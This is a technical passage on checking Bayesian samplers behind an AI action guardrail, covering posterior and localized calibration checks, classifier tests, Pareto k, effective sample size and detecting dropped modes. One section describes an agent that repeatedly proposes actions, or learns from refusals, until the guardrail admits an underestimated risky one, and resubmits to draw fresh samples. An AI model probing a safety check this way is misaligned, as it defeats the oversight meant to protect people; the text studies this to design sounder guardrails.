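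Picchini (2026), in *Amortized ratio-estimation importance sampling and localized simulation-based calibration for intractable likelihoods*, gives the general rule that true hypotheses drawn from an artificial prior should be compared with the posterior under that same prior. Picchini uses this rule to check a sampler near one posterior. The corrections for rare hypotheses that follow are derived from the rule, but Picchini does not propose them.

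One correction is to weight each simulation by the original prior probability of its true hypothesis divided by the artificial one. Simulations from C get a weight of 0.02 and the others 1.98. A correct sampler then passes, but C is back to 1% of the total weight. For the sampler that drops C, the top rank again has a share of 0.0199, so simulating C more often has no benefit.

A better approach is to change the sampler's posterior to match the artificial prior. For a Markov chain, the designers can put the artificial prior into the score and run the chain again. A trained network has the original prior built in, so they have to weight each of its draws by the artificial prior divided by the original. Each draw of C gets a weight of 50, and each draw of A or B about 0.5. On the example log, this raises the probability that a correct sampler gives C from 31.6% to 98%, as it should. A sampler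 that never draws C has none to reweight, so the truth ranks above every draw in half of all simulations, and a dozen simulations would be enough to expose the error.

This requires fewer simulations but more draws. If C has a prior of 0.00001, its exact posterior on the example log is about 0.0005, so 99 draws from a correct sampler will usually include no C, and the correct sampler will look just like the faulty one. Getting about 20 draws of C would take roughly 44,000 draws in total, which is practical for a fast network but not for a slow chain. The method also works only for harmful hypotheses that somebody has thought of and can simulate.

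### Posterior SBC

The designers can also let the observed data choose the artificial prior. Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior SBC*, run the sampler on the observed data and treat its draws as the true hypotheses. From each draw they simulate a new dataset, run the sampler on the old and new data together, and record the rank of the true hypothesis among the resulting draws. If inference is exact, the ranks are uniform, because

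posterior(h | old) × P(new | h) = P(new | old) × posterior(h | old and new)

This is the identity behind ordinary SBC, with the posterior given the old data in place of the prior.

The second run has to include the old data, or exact inference will look wrong. Cai, Greengard and colleagues (2024), in *Approximate posterior recalibration*, show this for a quantity with a normal prior of mean 0 and variance 1, measured once with noise of variance 1. If the measurement is 1, the exact posterior is centred at 0.5. New measurements simulated from it also average 0.5, but a posterior based on a new measurement alone uses the original prior again, so its centre averages 0.25. The true values therefore look too high, even though the inference is exact. Adjusting the exact posterior to remove this apparent error would move its centre from 0.5 to 0.75 and make it too narrow.

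With an exact sampler, posterior SBC on the valve log draws C as the truth in 31.6% of simulations, compared with 1% in ordinary SBC. Posterior SBC therefore needs eight simulations for a 95% chance of drawing C at least once, while ordinary SBC needs about 300.

Säilynoja and colleagues point out that the identity also holds when the model is wrong. Exact inference therefore passes even on a log that the model explains badly, so a pass is not evidence for the prior or the likelihood. If posterior SBC fails on the log behind a miss, and the designers trust the simulator and the model code, the sampler has inference error near that log.

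Säilynoja and colleagues compared posterior SBC with ordinary SBC, which they call prior SBC, on three problems. The first was a hierarchical model with 50 groups of five observations each, written in two mathematically equivalent ways. The centred version samples each group's mean directly, while the non-centred version samples how far that mean lies from the overall mean, in units of the spread between groups. The second was a model of the numbers of hare and lynx pelts that the Hudson Bay Company collected between 1900 and 1920. For the third, they trained neural networks on two models of human decision-making that combine behaviour with brain measurements.

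| Model and observed data | Prior SBC | Posterior SBC |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, groups far apart, little noise | Both versions pass | Centred passes, non-centred fails |
| Hierarchical, groups close together, much noise | Both versions pass | Centred fails, non-centred passes |
| Hares and lynxes | Fails on the joint likelihood | Passes |
| First decision model, two real datasets | Passes | Minor faults on one dataset |
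| Second decision model, same datasets | Passes | Severe fault in one parameter on both datasets |

The hierarchical model shows most clearly how an average can hide a fault. Which version of the model works depends on the data, because each produces a narrow, funnel-shaped posterior for one kind of dataset, and the chain explores funnels badly. Such datasets are a small part of what the prior generates. However, Säilynoja and colleagues chose the two observed datasets to be difficult, and the problem also triggered the usual Markov chain warnings. Each check used 500 simulations. In the prior SBC runs, 12% of the fits of the centred version had at least one divergence, a numerical warning of possible bias. Beyond these warnings, posterior SBC showed that the centred version tended to overestimate the spread between groups.

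In the hare and lynx example, prior SBC detected a problem that was irrelevant to the data at hand. The prior allowed many combinations of birth and death rates that produced unrealistic histories, and the sampler performed poorly on some of them. The real pelt counts ruled those combinations out. Fitting the difficult simulations also made prior SBC slow. It took 6.5 hours for 250 simulations, while posterior SBC took 2.5 hours for 500.

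Posterior SBC comes closest to serving as a guardrail in the decision models, which use an amortized sampler. Such networks have no counterpart to the convergence warnings for Markov chains, and running posterior SBC on them takes only a few seconds. The network must accept twice as much data as in the original analysis, so Säilynoja and colleagues trained it on datasets of varying size, and it passed prior SBC at both the original and doubled sizes. For the second model, posterior SBC on the real datasets still showed what they call "pathologically bad" calibration in the average time people took to encode what they saw. The real data may have differed from the training simulations, but the ranks alone cannot show whether they did.

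### A dropped hypothesis can pass

Posterior SBC cannot reveal a hypothesis that the sampler always drops. On the valve log, a sampler that drops C returns A and B with probabilities of 0.833 and 0.167. Posterior SBC draws the true hypotheses from this output, so it simulates every new log from A or B. The second run again divides all the probability between A and B in the correct proportions, which gives the posteriors of a model whose prior leaves C out. The identity holds for that model, so the sampler passes for every test quantity, however many simulations the designers run. Ordinary SBC can still catch the error because it draws the true hypotheses from the stated prior, which includes C.

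The same argument applies to any sampler that is exact for a different prior. For example, a sampler that gives C a tenth of its proper score on every log would pass. The faulty Stan code that Modrák and colleagues described would also pass, because its wrong exponent had the same effect as changing the prior.

Säilynoja and colleagues acknowledge that a biased method could remain consistent when it receives more data, but they consider this very unlikely. That is reasonable for the faults they study. A chain's bias in a funnel, for example, depends on the funnel's shape, which changes as data accumulate. They also expect numerical errors in solving differential equations to show up for a similar reason.

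It is much less reasonable for missed modes. A GFlowNet that never built C in training can be exact for A and B and still give C no probability on any log. Even a sampler that drops C only on some logs may go undetected. The new logs come from A or B, so on average they lower the exact posterior probability of C, which leaves few chances to see the sampler find C on other logs. The hare and lynx posterior had two modes, and Säilynoja and colleagues started their chains in the one with most of the mass, because chains with random starting points could get stuck in the other. If the chains never visited the smaller mode, posterior SBC would probably not have shown it. That mode had very little mass and did not matter for their purposes, but a small mode can matter a great deal when it represents a dangerous hypothesis.

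They also accept that the check can miss a faulty region with little posterior mass, and that errors in opposite directions can still cancel within the posterior. They describe passing the check as necessary but not sufficient for trusting the inference.

### Widening the neighbourhood

Picchini developed localized SBC partly because many approximate posteriors are too narrow. If the true hypotheses are drawn only from such a posterior, the check rarely tests nearby hypotheses to which the posterior gives too little probability. Localized SBC draws the true hypotheses from a wider distribution. In Picchini's version, the approximate posterior is a mixture of normal distributions, and the designer multiplies each standard deviation by a factor λ. When λ is 1 and the approximate posterior is exact, localized SBC reduces to posterior SBC.

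To reduce computation, Picchini fits a new local approximation for each λ using 2,000 simulations and checks it on another 2,000. A result for λ above 1 is therefore evidence about how well the method works in the wider region, but it doesn't directly test the posterior the method originally produced.

Picchini tried values of λ from 1 to 2 on an epidemic model with ten benchmark datasets. The method passed on eight datasets at λ = 1 and on none at λ = 2. On six, it passed at every value tested up to 1.5. On one dataset where the posterior was accurate, it passed at 1 but failed at 1.1, so a failure at a larger λ does not prove that the reported posterior is wrong. A pass at a larger λ also does not cancel a failure at a smaller one, because a wider region can dilute a fault near the centre. Picchini adds that a failure alone is not enough to identify the cause, which could be the local approximation,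 the limited number of simulations or a mistake in the code.

Widening helps when the sampler has found the right region but made it too small. It does little for a mode far from anything the sampler has found, because every normal distribution in the mixture keeps its centre. Picchini's implementation also removes components with negligible weight before widening the rest. For causal diagrams, a designer would first need to define a neighbourhood, perhaps all diagrams within one or two arrows of a draw, but a harmful hypothesis might differ by ten arrows. Picchini notes that the starting distribution can take other forms. A designer could therefore mix the sampler's posterior with a list of known harmful hypotheses, which would combine the focus of posterior SBC with deliberate simulation of C.

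### A classifier for one dataset

*L-C2ST* (2023) introduced another local check, the local classifier two-sample test. It still draws the true hypotheses from the stated prior, and it uses a classifier to focus on the observed data. As in the test that Delaunoy describes, the designers train the classifier on pairs of a hypothesis and a log to tell true hypotheses from the sampler's draws. They then fix the log at the observed one and examine the classifier's output for different hypotheses. If the sampler is exact for that log, an ideal classifier gives 0.5 for all of them.

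On the valve log, an ideal classifier would detect that the sampler drops C, even if the designers looked only at the sampler's own draws. The exact posterior probability of A is 0.570, but the sampler gives it 0.833, so the classifier's probability that A is the truth and not a draw would be 0.570 / (0.570 + 0.833), or about 0.41. It would be the same for B, and 1 for C. The classifier can detect this error, which posterior SBC misses, because it learns from pairs in which C is the truth.

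A real classifier needs enough of those pairs to train on. With a prior of 0.00001, 10,000 simulations would probably produce none, and the training data would also lack the logs where C matters. The classifier's output can also be wrong if the observed log is unlike any the model simulates. A deviation from 0.5 may then be the classifier's error rather than the sampler's.

*Simulation-Based Inference* explains that plotting the classifier's output over the space of hypotheses can show where the sampler gives too much or too little probability. The software library that Amerio describes includes this method alongside SBC and TARP.

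Chen and Bansal (2025), in *CoLT*, train a function to find the point where the sampler differs most from the exact posterior for each dataset. They report that this detects differences better than existing methods and locates them. Searching for the largest discrepancy suits a guardrail better than averaging does. But the function still learns from simulated pairs, so it can't test a hypothesis that never appears among them.

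### Actions that an agent selects

Calibration holds on average over hypotheses drawn from the prior, so any individual posterior may still be wrong after recalibration, as Cai and colleagues note. The cases a guardrail checks are not a random sample, since the agent chooses which actions to propose and may choose them because they get through.

As a hypothetical worked example, suppose 1,000 actions would all serve the agent's purpose, each has a true harm probability of 0.20, and the guardrail's limit is 0.10. The sampler estimates the harm probability correctly for 980 of them, at 0.01 for ten, and at 0.39 for the other ten, so the average estimate equals the true probability. If someone picks an action at random, the guardrail wrongly admits it 1% of the time. But an agent that keeps proposing actions until the guardrail admits one will always end up with one of the ten underestimated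 actions, whose true risk is twenty times the estimate. An agent that proposes actions at random has a 95% chance of finding one of these within about 300 attempts, and an agent that learns from refusals may need far fewer.

Exact inference doesn't have this weakness. For a given log, the exact posterior gives the correct harm probability under the model for every action, including whichever one the agent selects. This assumes that the agent has no information about the plant that the guardrail lacks. If the agent has seen the crossed wires, its choice of action is itself evidence, and the guardrail's model must account for that.

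An exact sampler can also be vulnerable if it takes too few draws. On the valve log, ten draws include no C about 2% of the time. If the guardrail takes ten new draws whenever the agent resubmits the same proposal, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts includes no C is about 90%. The designers can prevent this by reusing draws for repeated requests or by taking many more draws.

SBC can cover selected actions if the designers include the selection in the simulation. They draw a hypothesis, simulate a log, and let a test agent search for an action that the guardrail admits. The test quantity is the harm probability of the action the agent finds. It may depend on the data, as long as the agent has no access to the true hypothesis. The designers must compute the ranks from fresh draws, because the agent may have picked an action that only looked safe on the original ones. If the action's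 harm probability tends to be higher under the true hypothesis than under the fresh draws, the sampler underestimates the harm of the actions the agent finds. The result depends on how well the test agent searches, since a more capable agent may find actions that it missed.

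## Importance weights and the Pareto k diagnostic

Calibration checks test a sampler on simulated logs. The designers can also check it on the observed log, without simulating anything, if they can compute each draw's score and the sampler's probability of producing that draw. The importance weight is the score divided by that probability. It is large for hypotheses that the sampler draws too rarely and small for those it draws too often.

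### Weighted estimates and effective sample size

For a draw h, the weight is

w = score(h) / q(h)

If the sampler is exact, q(h) is score(h) / Z, so every weight equals Z. If it is not exact, the weights vary, but they still average Z over many draws as long as the sampler can produce every hypothesis with a score above zero. The designers can therefore use the weights to correct the sampler's estimate:

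estimated harm = sum of (w × harm probability) / sum of w

Dividing by the sum of the weights makes this a self-normalised estimate. The normalising constant Z cancels out, so we don't need to know it. The division also introduces a small bias, which shrinks as the number of draws grows.

Suppose the valve sampler gives C a probability of 0.01 and keeps A and B in the right proportion, at 0.825 and 0.165. The weights are about 0.0109 for A and B and 0.5 for C. A typical set of 100 draws has 83 of A, 16 of B and one of C. The plain average of their harm probabilities is 0.025, so the guardrail would open the valve. The weighted estimate is 0.296, which matches the exact posterior.

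That correction depends heavily on a single draw. The effective sample size (ESS) measures how evenly the weight is spread. As a share of the number of draws, S, it is

ESS = (sum of w)² / (S × sum of w²)

Equal weights give an ESS of 100%, and a single dominant weight gives about 1/S. For the 100 draws from the valve sampler, the ESS is 9.5%, so the weighted draws carry roughly as much information as nine or ten draws from the exact posterior. This is only a rough guide, because the formula does not depend on the quantity the designers want to estimate.

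### A sampler that is too narrow

The ESS can also be misleadingly high. Suppose the hypothesis is the rate at which the valve will leak, and the exact posterior is an exponential distribution with mean 1. A leak rate above 2 causes harm. The exact probability of harm is 0.135, so a guardrail with a limit of 0.10 should block. But the sampler produces an exponential distribution with mean 1/3, which gives a probability of harm of only 0.0025.

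*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) uses this pair of distributions as a test case. Apart from the constant Z, the weight of a leak rate x is exp(2x) / 3, which grows quickly in the region the sampler seldom draws from. The table shows the results of weighting draws spaced evenly through the sampler's distribution. Random draws would give less regular results.

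| Draws | Weighted mean (exact: 1) | Weighted probability of harm (exact: 0.135) | ESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.54 | 0 | 62% |
| 1,000 | 0.84 | 0.082 | 16% |
| 100,000 | 0.95 | 0.126 | 3.5% |

The ten draws have the highest ESS but the worst estimates. None of them reaches the region with the very large weights, so the weights look fairly even. As more draws reach it, the estimates improve, but the ESS falls towards zero because the weights have infinite variance. Vehtari and colleagues cite Chatterjee and Diaconis's warning that a variance computed from the weights is itself an importance sampling estimate, so it can fail along with the estimate it is supposed to check.

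### Fitting the tail

Pareto-smoothed importance sampling examines the largest weights more closely. It both produces a diagnostic, k, and makes the weighted estimate more stable. The procedure has four steps:

1. Sort the S weights.
2. Take the M largest, where M is 0.2 × S or 3 × √S, whichever is smaller, rounded down. For 1,000 draws, M is 94.
3. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to these weights, starting from u, the largest weight left out. Its density at a weight y is (1/σ) × (1 + k(y − u)/σ)^(−1/k − 1), where σ sets the scale and k sets the shape of the tail.
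4. Replace the M weights with evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted distribution. In order from the smallest, the z-th becomes u + (σ/k) × ((1 − (z − 0.5)/M)^(−k) − 1). Cut back any value above the largest original weight.

The replacement makes the estimate depend less on whether one extreme draw appears. Vehtari and colleagues chose the rule for M through extensive experiments and found that the results are not sensitive to its exact form. *Exploring Pareto smoothing in sequential Monte Carlo* (2026), which studies the method in samplers that reweight their draws in stages, gives the same rule.

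The shape k describes how slowly large weights become rarer. When k is positive, the chance that a weight exceeds y falls roughly as y to the power −1/k, and the distribution has finite moments only below order 1/k. The first moment is the mean and the second determines the variance, so if k is below 0.5, the variance is finite and the error of the weighted estimate eventually shrinks as one over the square root of the number of draws. If k is between 0.5 and 1, the mean is finite but the variance is not. The true k cannot exceed 1, because the mean weight, Z, is finite, but an estimate of k from a limited number of draws can.

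In the leak example, the chance of a weight above y falls as y to the power −1.5, so k is 2/3. A sampler with mean 1/2 would have a k of 0.5, and one with mean 1/10 would have a k of 0.9.

### The thresholds

Smoothing keeps the variance of the estimate finite even when k exceeds 0.5, but it introduces some bias. In the earlier *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015) found that estimates remained useful up to a k of about 0.7 and recommended a warning above that value. The 2024 paper adds a theoretical argument and a rule of thumb for the number of draws needed for a reliable estimate, which is 10 to the power 1/(1 − k).

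| k | Order of the highest finite moment | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | about 2,200 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 100,000 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 10 billion |

Solving the rule for k gives a limit of 1 − 1/log10(S) for S draws. The limit is 0.5 for 100 draws and 0.67 for 1,000, and it reaches 0.7 at about 2,000 draws, where Vehtari and colleagues cap it. When k is above 0.7, more draws still help, but bias dominates the error and the usual estimate no longer shows how large the error is. Convergence is also slow, since halving the error at a k of 0.7 takes about ten times as many draws, compared with four times for an ordinary average.

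With 1,000 draws, the leak example is exactly at the limit. Its weighted probability of harm in the table is 0.082, so the guardrail would still wrongly admit the action. Smoothing would hardly change this, since evenly spaced draws already have the kind of weights that smoothing produces. The thresholds are about the general reliability of weighted estimates, but this decision depends on a region that contains only two of the 1,000 draws. Vehtari and colleagues suggest also computing k for the weight multiplied by the quantity of interest, but two non-zero values are too few to fit a tail.

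The estimate of k also depends on the number of draws. In the 2015 paper, three pairs of exact and approximate distributions gave estimates of 0.66, 0.66 and 0.64 with 100 draws. With many more draws, the estimates settled at 0.66, 0.47 and −0.28. The third pair had the heaviest tails, and the approximate distribution's tails were only slightly thinner than the exact distribution's. This pair's largest weights levelled off as draws accumulated, so the approximation looked poor only in small samples.

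### Testing variational inference

Variational inference usually measures how close an approximation is to the posterior by averaging over the approximation's own draws, so errors in regions it rarely samples carry little penalty. As a result, the approximation's tails are often too thin, which produces a few very large weights. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018) proposed k as a test for this in *Yes, but Did It Work?*. They treat k below 0.5 as good, between 0.5 and 0.7 as imperfect but usable, and above 0.7 as a reason to adjust the method or switch to Markov chain Monte Carlo.

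The first example was a linear regression with 100 coefficients and 10,000 observations. When the optimisation ran until the fit had nearly stopped improving, k was 0.61. With the software's default stopping rule, k was 4.4, which showed that the optimisation had stopped too early.

One logistic regression experiment used increasingly correlated input variables. The approximation treated the coefficients as independent, so it became worse as the correlation increased, and k mostly rose. But its predictions on new data improved, because correlated inputs make the outcomes easier to predict, so judging the inference by its predictions would have led to the wrong conclusion. The gap between the approximate and exact predictions grew sharply at a k of about 0.7, which supports the threshold.

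They also tested a hierarchical model of eight schools in the centred and non-centred versions that Säilynoja and colleagues later compared. The k was 1.00 for the centred version and 0.64 for the non-centred one. The non-centred approximation was much closer to the exact posterior, consistent with its lower k. For a model that used 7,129 measurements to classify 72 leukaemia samples, variational inference took a few minutes while Markov chains took hours, but its k was 9.8.

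These values apply to all the parameters together. Yao and colleagues prove that k for a single parameter is never larger than the joint k, but they advise against relying on single-parameter values. Calculating one requires the exact distribution of that parameter, which is usually unknown. In the centred schools model, the single-parameter values were also misleadingly small because the approximation was too wide for those parameters.

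### What k measures

A low k does not show that the sampler's own draws are accurate. In *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds*, Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues (2020) call the link between k and accuracy "only heuristic" and report experiments in which poor approximations had a low k. They also prove that a sampler's mean can be off by any number of posterior standard deviations even when its weights are well-behaved.

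Their proof uses Weibull distributions, which have very long tails when their shape parameter is small. If the exact posterior has shape 1/2 and the sampler has shape 1/4, the exact mean is 2 and the sampler's mean is 24. That error is almost five times the standard deviation of the exact posterior. But no weight is more than twice the average, so the true k is not positive, and the ESS approaches about 68% of the number of draws. The two distributions give similar probabilities to most regions, but the sampler puts slightly too much probability on enormous values, which dominate its mean. Huggins and colleagues therefore bound the error with the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

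Harm probabilities lie between zero and one, so enormous values cannot distort a guardrail's estimate in this way. The weights even set a limit on its error. If the sampler's estimate of harm is m and the true long-run ESS is E, the exact probability of harm is at most

m + √(m × (1 − m) × (1/E − 1))

This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the covariance between the weights and the harm probabilities. If a sampler estimates harm at 0.017 and E is above about 71%, the exact value must be below 0.10. But the designers have only an estimate of E, which can be far from the true value, as the leak example shows.

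Conversely, some estimates may be good even when k is high. Yao and colleagues note that variational inference can give good central estimates even when the full approximation is far from the posterior, and k will then probably indicate a poor fit. This matters when only a few parameters are of interest. *Variational Inference for Acceleration of SN Ia Photometric Distance Estimation with BayeSN* (Uzsoy, Thorp and colleagues, 2024) fits 28 parameters to the light of each exploding star, mainly to find its distance. Of these, 24 describe small residual variations. The paper reports k, but it also compares the distances with those from Markov chains. The two sets were similar, and the variational ones took about a tenth of the time to compute. That comparison is more direct evidence about the distances than k, which assesses all 28 parameters together.

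Pareto k measures how heavy the upper tail of the weights is, and therefore how well weighting can correct the sampler with the available draws. In the Weibull example, the unweighted draws are badly wrong, but weighting would correct the estimate of the mean. A guardrail that passes the k test should use the weighted estimate of harm, because that is the estimate the test supports.

### Weighting as the second of three steps

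Li, Vehtari and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Bayesian Workflow*, use k to decide when a trained network needs help. They first train the network on simulated data and check it with SBC. Each observed dataset then goes through up to three steps:

1. The network produces draws, and a test measures how far the dataset's summary statistics lie from those of the training data. The workflow accepts the draws unless the distance is among the largest 5% seen in training.
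2. For the remaining datasets, it weights and smooths the same draws, and accepts the result if k is at most 0.7.
3. If k is higher, it runs 2,048 short Markov chains, starting from the earlier draws, and accepts their output if a convergence check shows that the chains agree.

Importance weighting suits these networks better than it suits variational inference. Their training penalises them for giving little probability to the true parameter values, so an undertrained network tends to produce a posterior that is too wide instead of too narrow. Weighting can usually correct this when there are not too many parameters.

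Li and colleagues tried the workflow on four problems. The first modeled the distribution of extreme values, with test data simulated from a prior twice as wide as the one used in training. The second was a standard regression benchmark with yes-or-no outcomes. The other two used real data, from experiments on perception in mice and from an online test of implicit associations.

| Problem | Datasets | Accepted from network | Accepted after weighting | Accepted from chains | Unresolved | Workflow time (minutes) | Chains alone (minutes) |
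|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme values | 1,000 | 523 | 357 | 87 | 33 | 15 | 85 |
| Yes-or-no regression | 10,000 | 9,519 | 425 | 56 | 0 | 5 | 688 |
| Mouse perception | 8,526 | 7,213 | 1,215 | 69 | 29 | 37 | 2,217 |
| Human decisions | 15,000 | 13,498 | 827 | 554 | 121 | 659 | 11,594 |

The whole workflow, including training, took about half a day of computing. Li and colleagues estimate that chains alone would have taken about ten days. Weighting succeeded for three quarters of the datasets that reached that step. The weighted draws were almost as close to a careful reference posterior as the draws from the chains, in samples of up to 100 datasets of each kind.

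The weak point is the first step, which accepted 89% of all the datasets without computing importance weights. It tests whether a dataset is unusual, which is only a proxy for whether the posterior is accurate. For the yes-or-no regression, the draws it rejected were mostly good, because the test data came from the same prior as the training data and the step rejects about 5% of such datasets by design. Li and colleagues also found that some datasets close to the training data had poor posteriors, and they acknowledge that the workflow can occasionally accept draws from such datasets. They advise sending every dataset to the second step when accuracy matters more than speed.

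That advice suits a guardrail, and weighting requires a moderate amount of computation. It took about two seconds per dataset on the human decisions problem, which was the slowest. At that rate, weighting all 15,000 datasets would take about eight hours, compared with eight days for running chains on all of them.

### What the designers must be able to compute

The workflow requires the prior and likelihood of each draw, so it does not apply to models that exist only as simulators. It also requires the probability or density with which the network generates each draw. Many networks can provide this, but a Markov chain cannot, because nobody knows the probability that it reaches a given hypothesis after a given number of steps. The workflow also does not apply to a predictor that outputs a probability of harm directly, because there are no draws to weight.

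GFlowNets are an intermediate case. The network reports the probability of each construction step, but q(h) is the sum over all the paths that lead to h. A causal diagram with ten arrows has more than 3.6 million such paths if the network can add the arrows in any order. The designers can instead weight the path that the network actually took:

w(path) = score(h) × (product of the backward probabilities) / (product of the forward probabilities)

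The training condition for GFlowNets requires this quantity to equal Z on every path. The path weights are valid for estimating harm even when this condition fails, because their average over the paths by which the network reaches h is the ordinary weight, score(h) / q(h).

However, path weights vary more than ordinary weights, which can make a correct sampler look faulty. Suppose a GFlowNet samples the valve hypotheses with the correct probabilities. It builds C by one path with probability 0.300 and by another with probability 0.016, for the correct total of 0.316. If each backward probability is one half, the path weights are 0.008 and 0.156, whereas the ordinary weight of C is 0.0158. Even if the path weights for A and B don't vary, the ESS over paths is only 43%.

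A low ESS or high k over paths can therefore mean that the network's forward and backward probabilities do not match over paths, even though the final distribution is correct. To distinguish this mismatch from an error in the final distribution, the designers can estimate q(h) by sampling many backward paths from h and averaging the ratio of forward to backward probability. The problem does not arise if each object has only one path, as when a network generates a sentence from left to right.

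### When the hypotheses are discrete

The theory behind k describes weights that can grow without limit. If there are finitely many hypotheses and the sampler can draw all of them, the weights have a maximum, so all their moments are finite. The true k is then not positive, however bad the sampler is.

For a very large set of hypotheses, k can still be useful, because the draws may never come near the largest weight. Vehtari and colleagues show this with continuous distributions whose weights also have an upper limit. They took 10,000 draws from a sampler with slightly heavier tails than the normal distribution it was meant to approximate, and increased the number of dimensions from 1 to 1,024. By 128 dimensions, only a few draws had any appreciable weight. In 1,024 dimensions, the upper limit was about 2 × 10^77, far above any weight they observed. The estimated k correctly indicated failure,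 even though the variance of the weights was finite throughout.

The Pareto fit fails when there are only a few hypotheses. In 1,000 draws from the sampler that gives C a probability of 0.01, the 94 largest weights would be about ten weights of 0.5 and 84 of 0.0109, which is also the cutoff. No smooth curve describes such a tail, and smoothing would replace correct weights with wrong ones. The designers would do better to list the distinct hypotheses among the draws and normalise their scores. This gives the exact posterior once A, B and C have each appeared.

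A discrete problem can also hide a heavy tail completely. Vehtari and colleagues cite an artificial example by Chatterjee and Diaconis in which the weights usually look harmless in a small sample, but say they have not seen this in their own simulations and applications, except with very few draws. It can easily happen in the valve example. If the sampler gives C a probability of 0.0001 on the observed log, C does not appear in about 90% of runs with 1,000 draws. In those runs, all the weights are equal, the ESS is 100% and the estimated harm is 0.017. In most of the other runs, C appears once with a weight of 50, the ESS drops to about 0.15% and the estimated harm rises to 0.74. More draws would eventually bring the estimate to 0.296, but if the sampler gives C zero probability, the weights stay equal however many draws the designers take.

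## Detecting modes the sampler never visits

A sampler that never draws C has equal weights and an effective sample size (ESS) of 100%, just as an exact sampler does. But each of its weights is 0.0108, the combined score of A and B, while each of an exact sampler's weights is Z, or 0.0158. Since 0.0108 is 68.4% of 0.0158, the sampler misses 31.6% of the posterior mass. The designers cannot do this calculation from the draws because they do not know Z.

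### Why the sampler's own draws are not enough

A different statistic computed from the same draws would not help. Suppose the log were impossible under crossed wires, so that C had a likelihood of 0 instead of 0.50. A sampler that returned only A and B would then be exact, but the designers would have the same draws, scores and probabilities as before. Any diagnostic they computed from these, including Pareto k, would give the same result whether the sampler was exact or was missing nearly a third of the posterior. To tell the difference, they need the score of a hypothesis the sampler did not draw, or independent information about Z.

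Xu (2026), in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, a preprint about neural samplers, measures how misleading the ESS can be. The target was a mixture of eight well-separated normal distributions in 16 dimensions. A hand-built sampler that reproduced one component exactly and ignored the other seven had an ESS between 0.979 and 0.996, although it missed 87% of the mass. Trained normalizing flows failed in the same way. These networks turn draws from a simple distribution into draws from a complicated one and report the density of each draw. Flows that reached only two of the eight components had ESS values of 0.907, 0.927 and 0.965 while missing 78% to 87% of the mass.

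Xu also proves a general bound, which compares the sampler's density with the exact posterior restricted to the region the sampler covers. If the logs of the two densities are within δ of each other everywhere in that region, the long-run ESS is at least e^(−4δ). For a δ of 0.05, that is 82%, however much posterior mass lies outside the region.

Feng, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Mode Coverage in Normalizing Flow Boltzmann Generators via Log-Ratio Variation*, call this a "fake ESS" and explain how training produces it. Like the GFlowNet that never built C, many networks are trained on their own draws, so training doesn't push them to add a mode they miss. Training on draws from the exact posterior would avoid this, but practitioners usually have to approximate those draws. If the approximation misses a mode, the trained network can miss it too and still have an ESS close to 100%.

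### Unvisited modes and wrongly weighted ones

A sampler can also visit every mode but in the wrong proportions. Xu's measure of missing mass covers both faults. If p is the exact posterior probability of a mode and q is the probability that the sampler gives it, then

missing mass = sum over modes of max(p − q, 0)

Xu splits this total into the part from modes the sampler never visits and the part from modes it visits too rarely. Two samplers for the valve show why the split matters. One never draws C, and the other draws it 1% of the time, as in the earlier example for importance weights.

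| Probability of C under the sampler | Missing mass | Long-run ESS | Average weight (Z is 0.0158) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.316 | 100% | 0.0108 |
| 0.01 | 0.306 | 9.5% | 0.0158 |

The samplers miss almost the same amount, but each passes a check that the other fails. The ESS falls when the weights are uneven, which happens only if the sampler sometimes draws C. The average weight is the total score of the hypotheses the sampler can draw, which equals Z × (1 − the mass of the unvisited modes), so comparing it with an independent estimate of Z reveals unvisited modes. But if the sampler gives every hypothesis some probability, the average weight is Z in the long run, no matter how wrong the proportions are.

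Xu tested this on twelve samplers that reached every mode, but most sampled them in the wrong proportions, with up to 64% of the mass missing. Comparing normalising constants detected no missing mass for any of the samplers, while the ESS fell as low as 1.3%. Both faults also arose in training. Two versions of one network, differing in a single training setting, were missing 57% and 56% of the mass on the same problem, although one reached only one of the 32 modes and the other reached all of them.

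With a limited number of draws, a mode that the sampler rarely visits behaves like one it never visits. If the sampler gives C a probability of 0.0001, most runs of 1,000 draws have an average weight of 0.0108. The long-run average is still correct, but comparing such a run's average with an accurate independent value of Z would reveal the fault.

The designers can use an estimate of the unvisited mass to bound the probability of harm. Suppose the weighted draws are accurate for the modes the sampler visits and give a harm probability of m, and the unvisited modes have mass M. At worst, harm is certain under every unvisited mode, so the exact probability of harm is at most (1 − M) × m + M. With m = 0.017 and a limit of 0.10, the guardrail can safely admit the action only if M is below about 0.084.

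### Exact draws and the forward ESS

If the designers have draws from the exact posterior, they can check whether the sampler covers them. Vaitl, Nicoli and colleagues (2022), in *Gradients should stay on Path*, use this idea to estimate the ESS in two ways. Let w be the importance weight divided by Z, so that its average over the sampler's draws is 1. Then

ESS = 1 / (average of w² over the sampler's draws) = 1 / (average of w over exact draws)

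The first average gives the reverse ESS, the version used so far, and the second gives the forward ESS. They are equal in the long run if the sampler can produce every hypothesis, but they can differ greatly in practice. When C has a probability of 0.0001 under the sampler, the reverse ESS from 1,000 draws is usually 100%. In contrast, 100 exact draws would include C about 32 times, each with a w of about 3,160, and would give a forward ESS of about 0.1%, which is correct.

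Vaitl and colleagues trained flows on a standard quantum mechanics problem, the path of a particle that can sit in either of two wells. They described the path by the particle's position at 8 to 64 points in time. In one set of experiments, a standard method that trained the flow on its own draws had a reverse ESS of 0.99 but a forward ESS of 0.03 with eight points. With 64 points, all five training methods had a reverse ESS of at least 0.90 and a forward ESS of 0.00.

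Exact draws also provide an estimate of Z. Nicoli, Anders and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating Mode-Collapse for Flow-based Sampling of Lattice Field Theories*, average the reciprocal of the unnormalised weight over exact draws, which gives 1/Z. In the valve example, with a sampler that never draws C, the reciprocal is 92.6 for A and B and zero for C. A and B make up 68.4% of the exact draws, so the average is 63.3, which is 1/0.0158. Multiplying 63.3 by the sampler's own average weight, 0.0108, gives 0.684, the share of the posterior that the sampler covers.

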